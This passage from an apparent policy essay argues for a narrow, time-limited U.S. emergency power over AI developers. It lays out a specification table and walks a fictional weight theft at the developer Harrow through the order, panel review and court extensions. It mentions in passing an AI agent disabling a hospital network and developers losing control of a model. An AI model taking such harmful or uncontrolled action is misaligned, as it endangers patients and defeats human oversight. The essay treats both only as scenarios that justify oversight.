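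A law written during a crisis is also likely to be broader than one written before it, because legislators who have just seen an AI agent disable a hospital network will not want a long debate about time limits and appeals. Officials who lack a suitable power will stretch the ones they have, which is bad for both developers and the law.

The case for waiting is that nobody knows what the first AI emergency will look like. A law drafted after Metcalf would have prepared the country for rifle attacks on important substations, but not for a compromised software update. Officials could also misjudge what to order, as TSA did with its first prescribed measures for pipelines. Ordering a developer to switch off a widely used model could interrupt work at thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities.

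A new power also passes to every later president, including any whom the lawmakers who created it would never have trusted with it. This is the most serious objection, but it applies equally to the broad powers that presidents already have. Waiting to pass a specific AI law leaves those powers in place and adds none of the limits that such a law could contain.

On balance, Congress should legislate now, but narrowly. It should start with theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, where people can already describe useful orders, and the power should expire after four years. Congress would then have to decide whether to renew it, probably with a much better idea of what AI incidents look like.

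### A specification, and a theft to test it

The specification below combines the grid's short time limits and list of triggering events with a stronger outside check than either the grid or TSA has. "The agency" means the one that would write the binding rules for AI developers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agency's director finds in writing that someone has stolen a covered model's weights, or that a developer has lost control of a model, or that either is about to happen. The director must also find that serious harm could follow before a court or an ordinary rule could prevent it. |
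| Permitted orders | Preserve evidence; isolate named machines or accounts; restrict access to weights; fix a named flaw; check for signs of the same attack; suspend a named model, but only if its continued operation would add to the harm. |
| Forbidden orders | Hand over a model for the government's use; remove a safeguard; change a contract or a public statement. |
| Time limit | 15 days. A judge can extend particular measures by 15 days at a time, up to 90 days in total. |
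| Ratification | Five people from outside the agency, with technical or legal expertise and Senate confirmation, vote on each measure within five days. A measure that they don't approve lapses. |
| Appeal | The company can ask the director to reconsider within 24 hours and can have a hearing before a federal judge within seven days. The order stays in force unless the director or the judge suspends it. |
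| Costs and liability | A company that follows an order isn't liable for doing so, unless it is grossly negligent. The government pays the reasonable costs of companies that had no part in causing the incident. |
| Publicity | The agency tells Congress within 24 hours and publishes the order within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker. |

The outside panel provides speed and expertise, since few judges could tell in an afternoon whether isolating a particular server would help. But a president might pressure the panel or remove its members, and the Supreme Court has made such removals easier in recent years, so the specification leaves extensions to a judge. The 15-day limit is close to one judges already know, since a federal court's temporary order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days.

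Suppose engineers at Harrow, the large fictional developer, discover on a Monday morning that someone has copied a compressed, 250-gigabyte version of the company's best model from an ordinary research server. The thief used a contractor's login and sent the copy to machines rented from an American cloud company. Harrow calls the agency at noon.

**Day 1.** By evening the director has signed a two-page finding and an order. The cloud company must isolate the rented machines and keep their contents. Harrow must block the contractor's account, save its logs and move all other compressed copies to guarded storage that no more than ten people may access. The agency sends the technical details to every other developer, and each has 24 hours to look for signs of the same attack.

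**Day 2.** The cloud company finds that the thief had already sent one copy abroad on Sunday night, and no order can bring it back. The FBI starts looking for the thief, and the agency warns hospitals and utilities that someone may soon use the model to attack their networks.

On day 3, the director, under pressure to do something visible, orders Harrow to suspend its public service. Harrow asks the director to reconsider. The thief has a working copy and doesn't need Harrow's website, so cutting off customers would not reduce the danger. It would cost Harrow about $16.4 million a day in revenue, or $247 million over 15 days. The director refuses to change the order.

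**On day 5,** the panel approves the original measures but votes down the suspension, because the director has not shown that Harrow's public service adds to the harm. Harrow has lost about two days' revenue because the director could act before anyone else had checked the decision.

**Day 8.** At a hearing, Harrow's engineers explain that ten people can't keep the guarded storage running day and night. The judge raises the limit to 25.

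**Day 15.** Investigators are still copying the disks at the cloud company, so the agency asks the judge to extend only the part of the order that covers those disks. The judge agrees. The rest of the order lapses because Harrow has fixed the weaknesses the thief used.

The last measure ends on day 30. By then, the agency has started work on a permanent rule that treats a compressed copy like the full weights, and developers will be able to comment on it.

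The order secured the evidence and closed the same route at other companies, but it did not recover the copy that went abroad. With today's powers, officials could have got a warrant for the rented machines, but compliance with nearly everything they asked of Harrow and its competitors would have been voluntary.

In a variation of this case, an official tells Harrow on day 3 that the agency will drop the suspension if Harrow deletes a contract clause forbidding use of its model for mass surveillance. The specification forbids an order to change a contract, so Harrow could ask the judge to strike down a written demand. If the official makes the offer by telephone, there is no order to challenge. The law should therefore require officials to make every demand during an emergency in writing, and let a company challenge an unwritten demand before the same judge.
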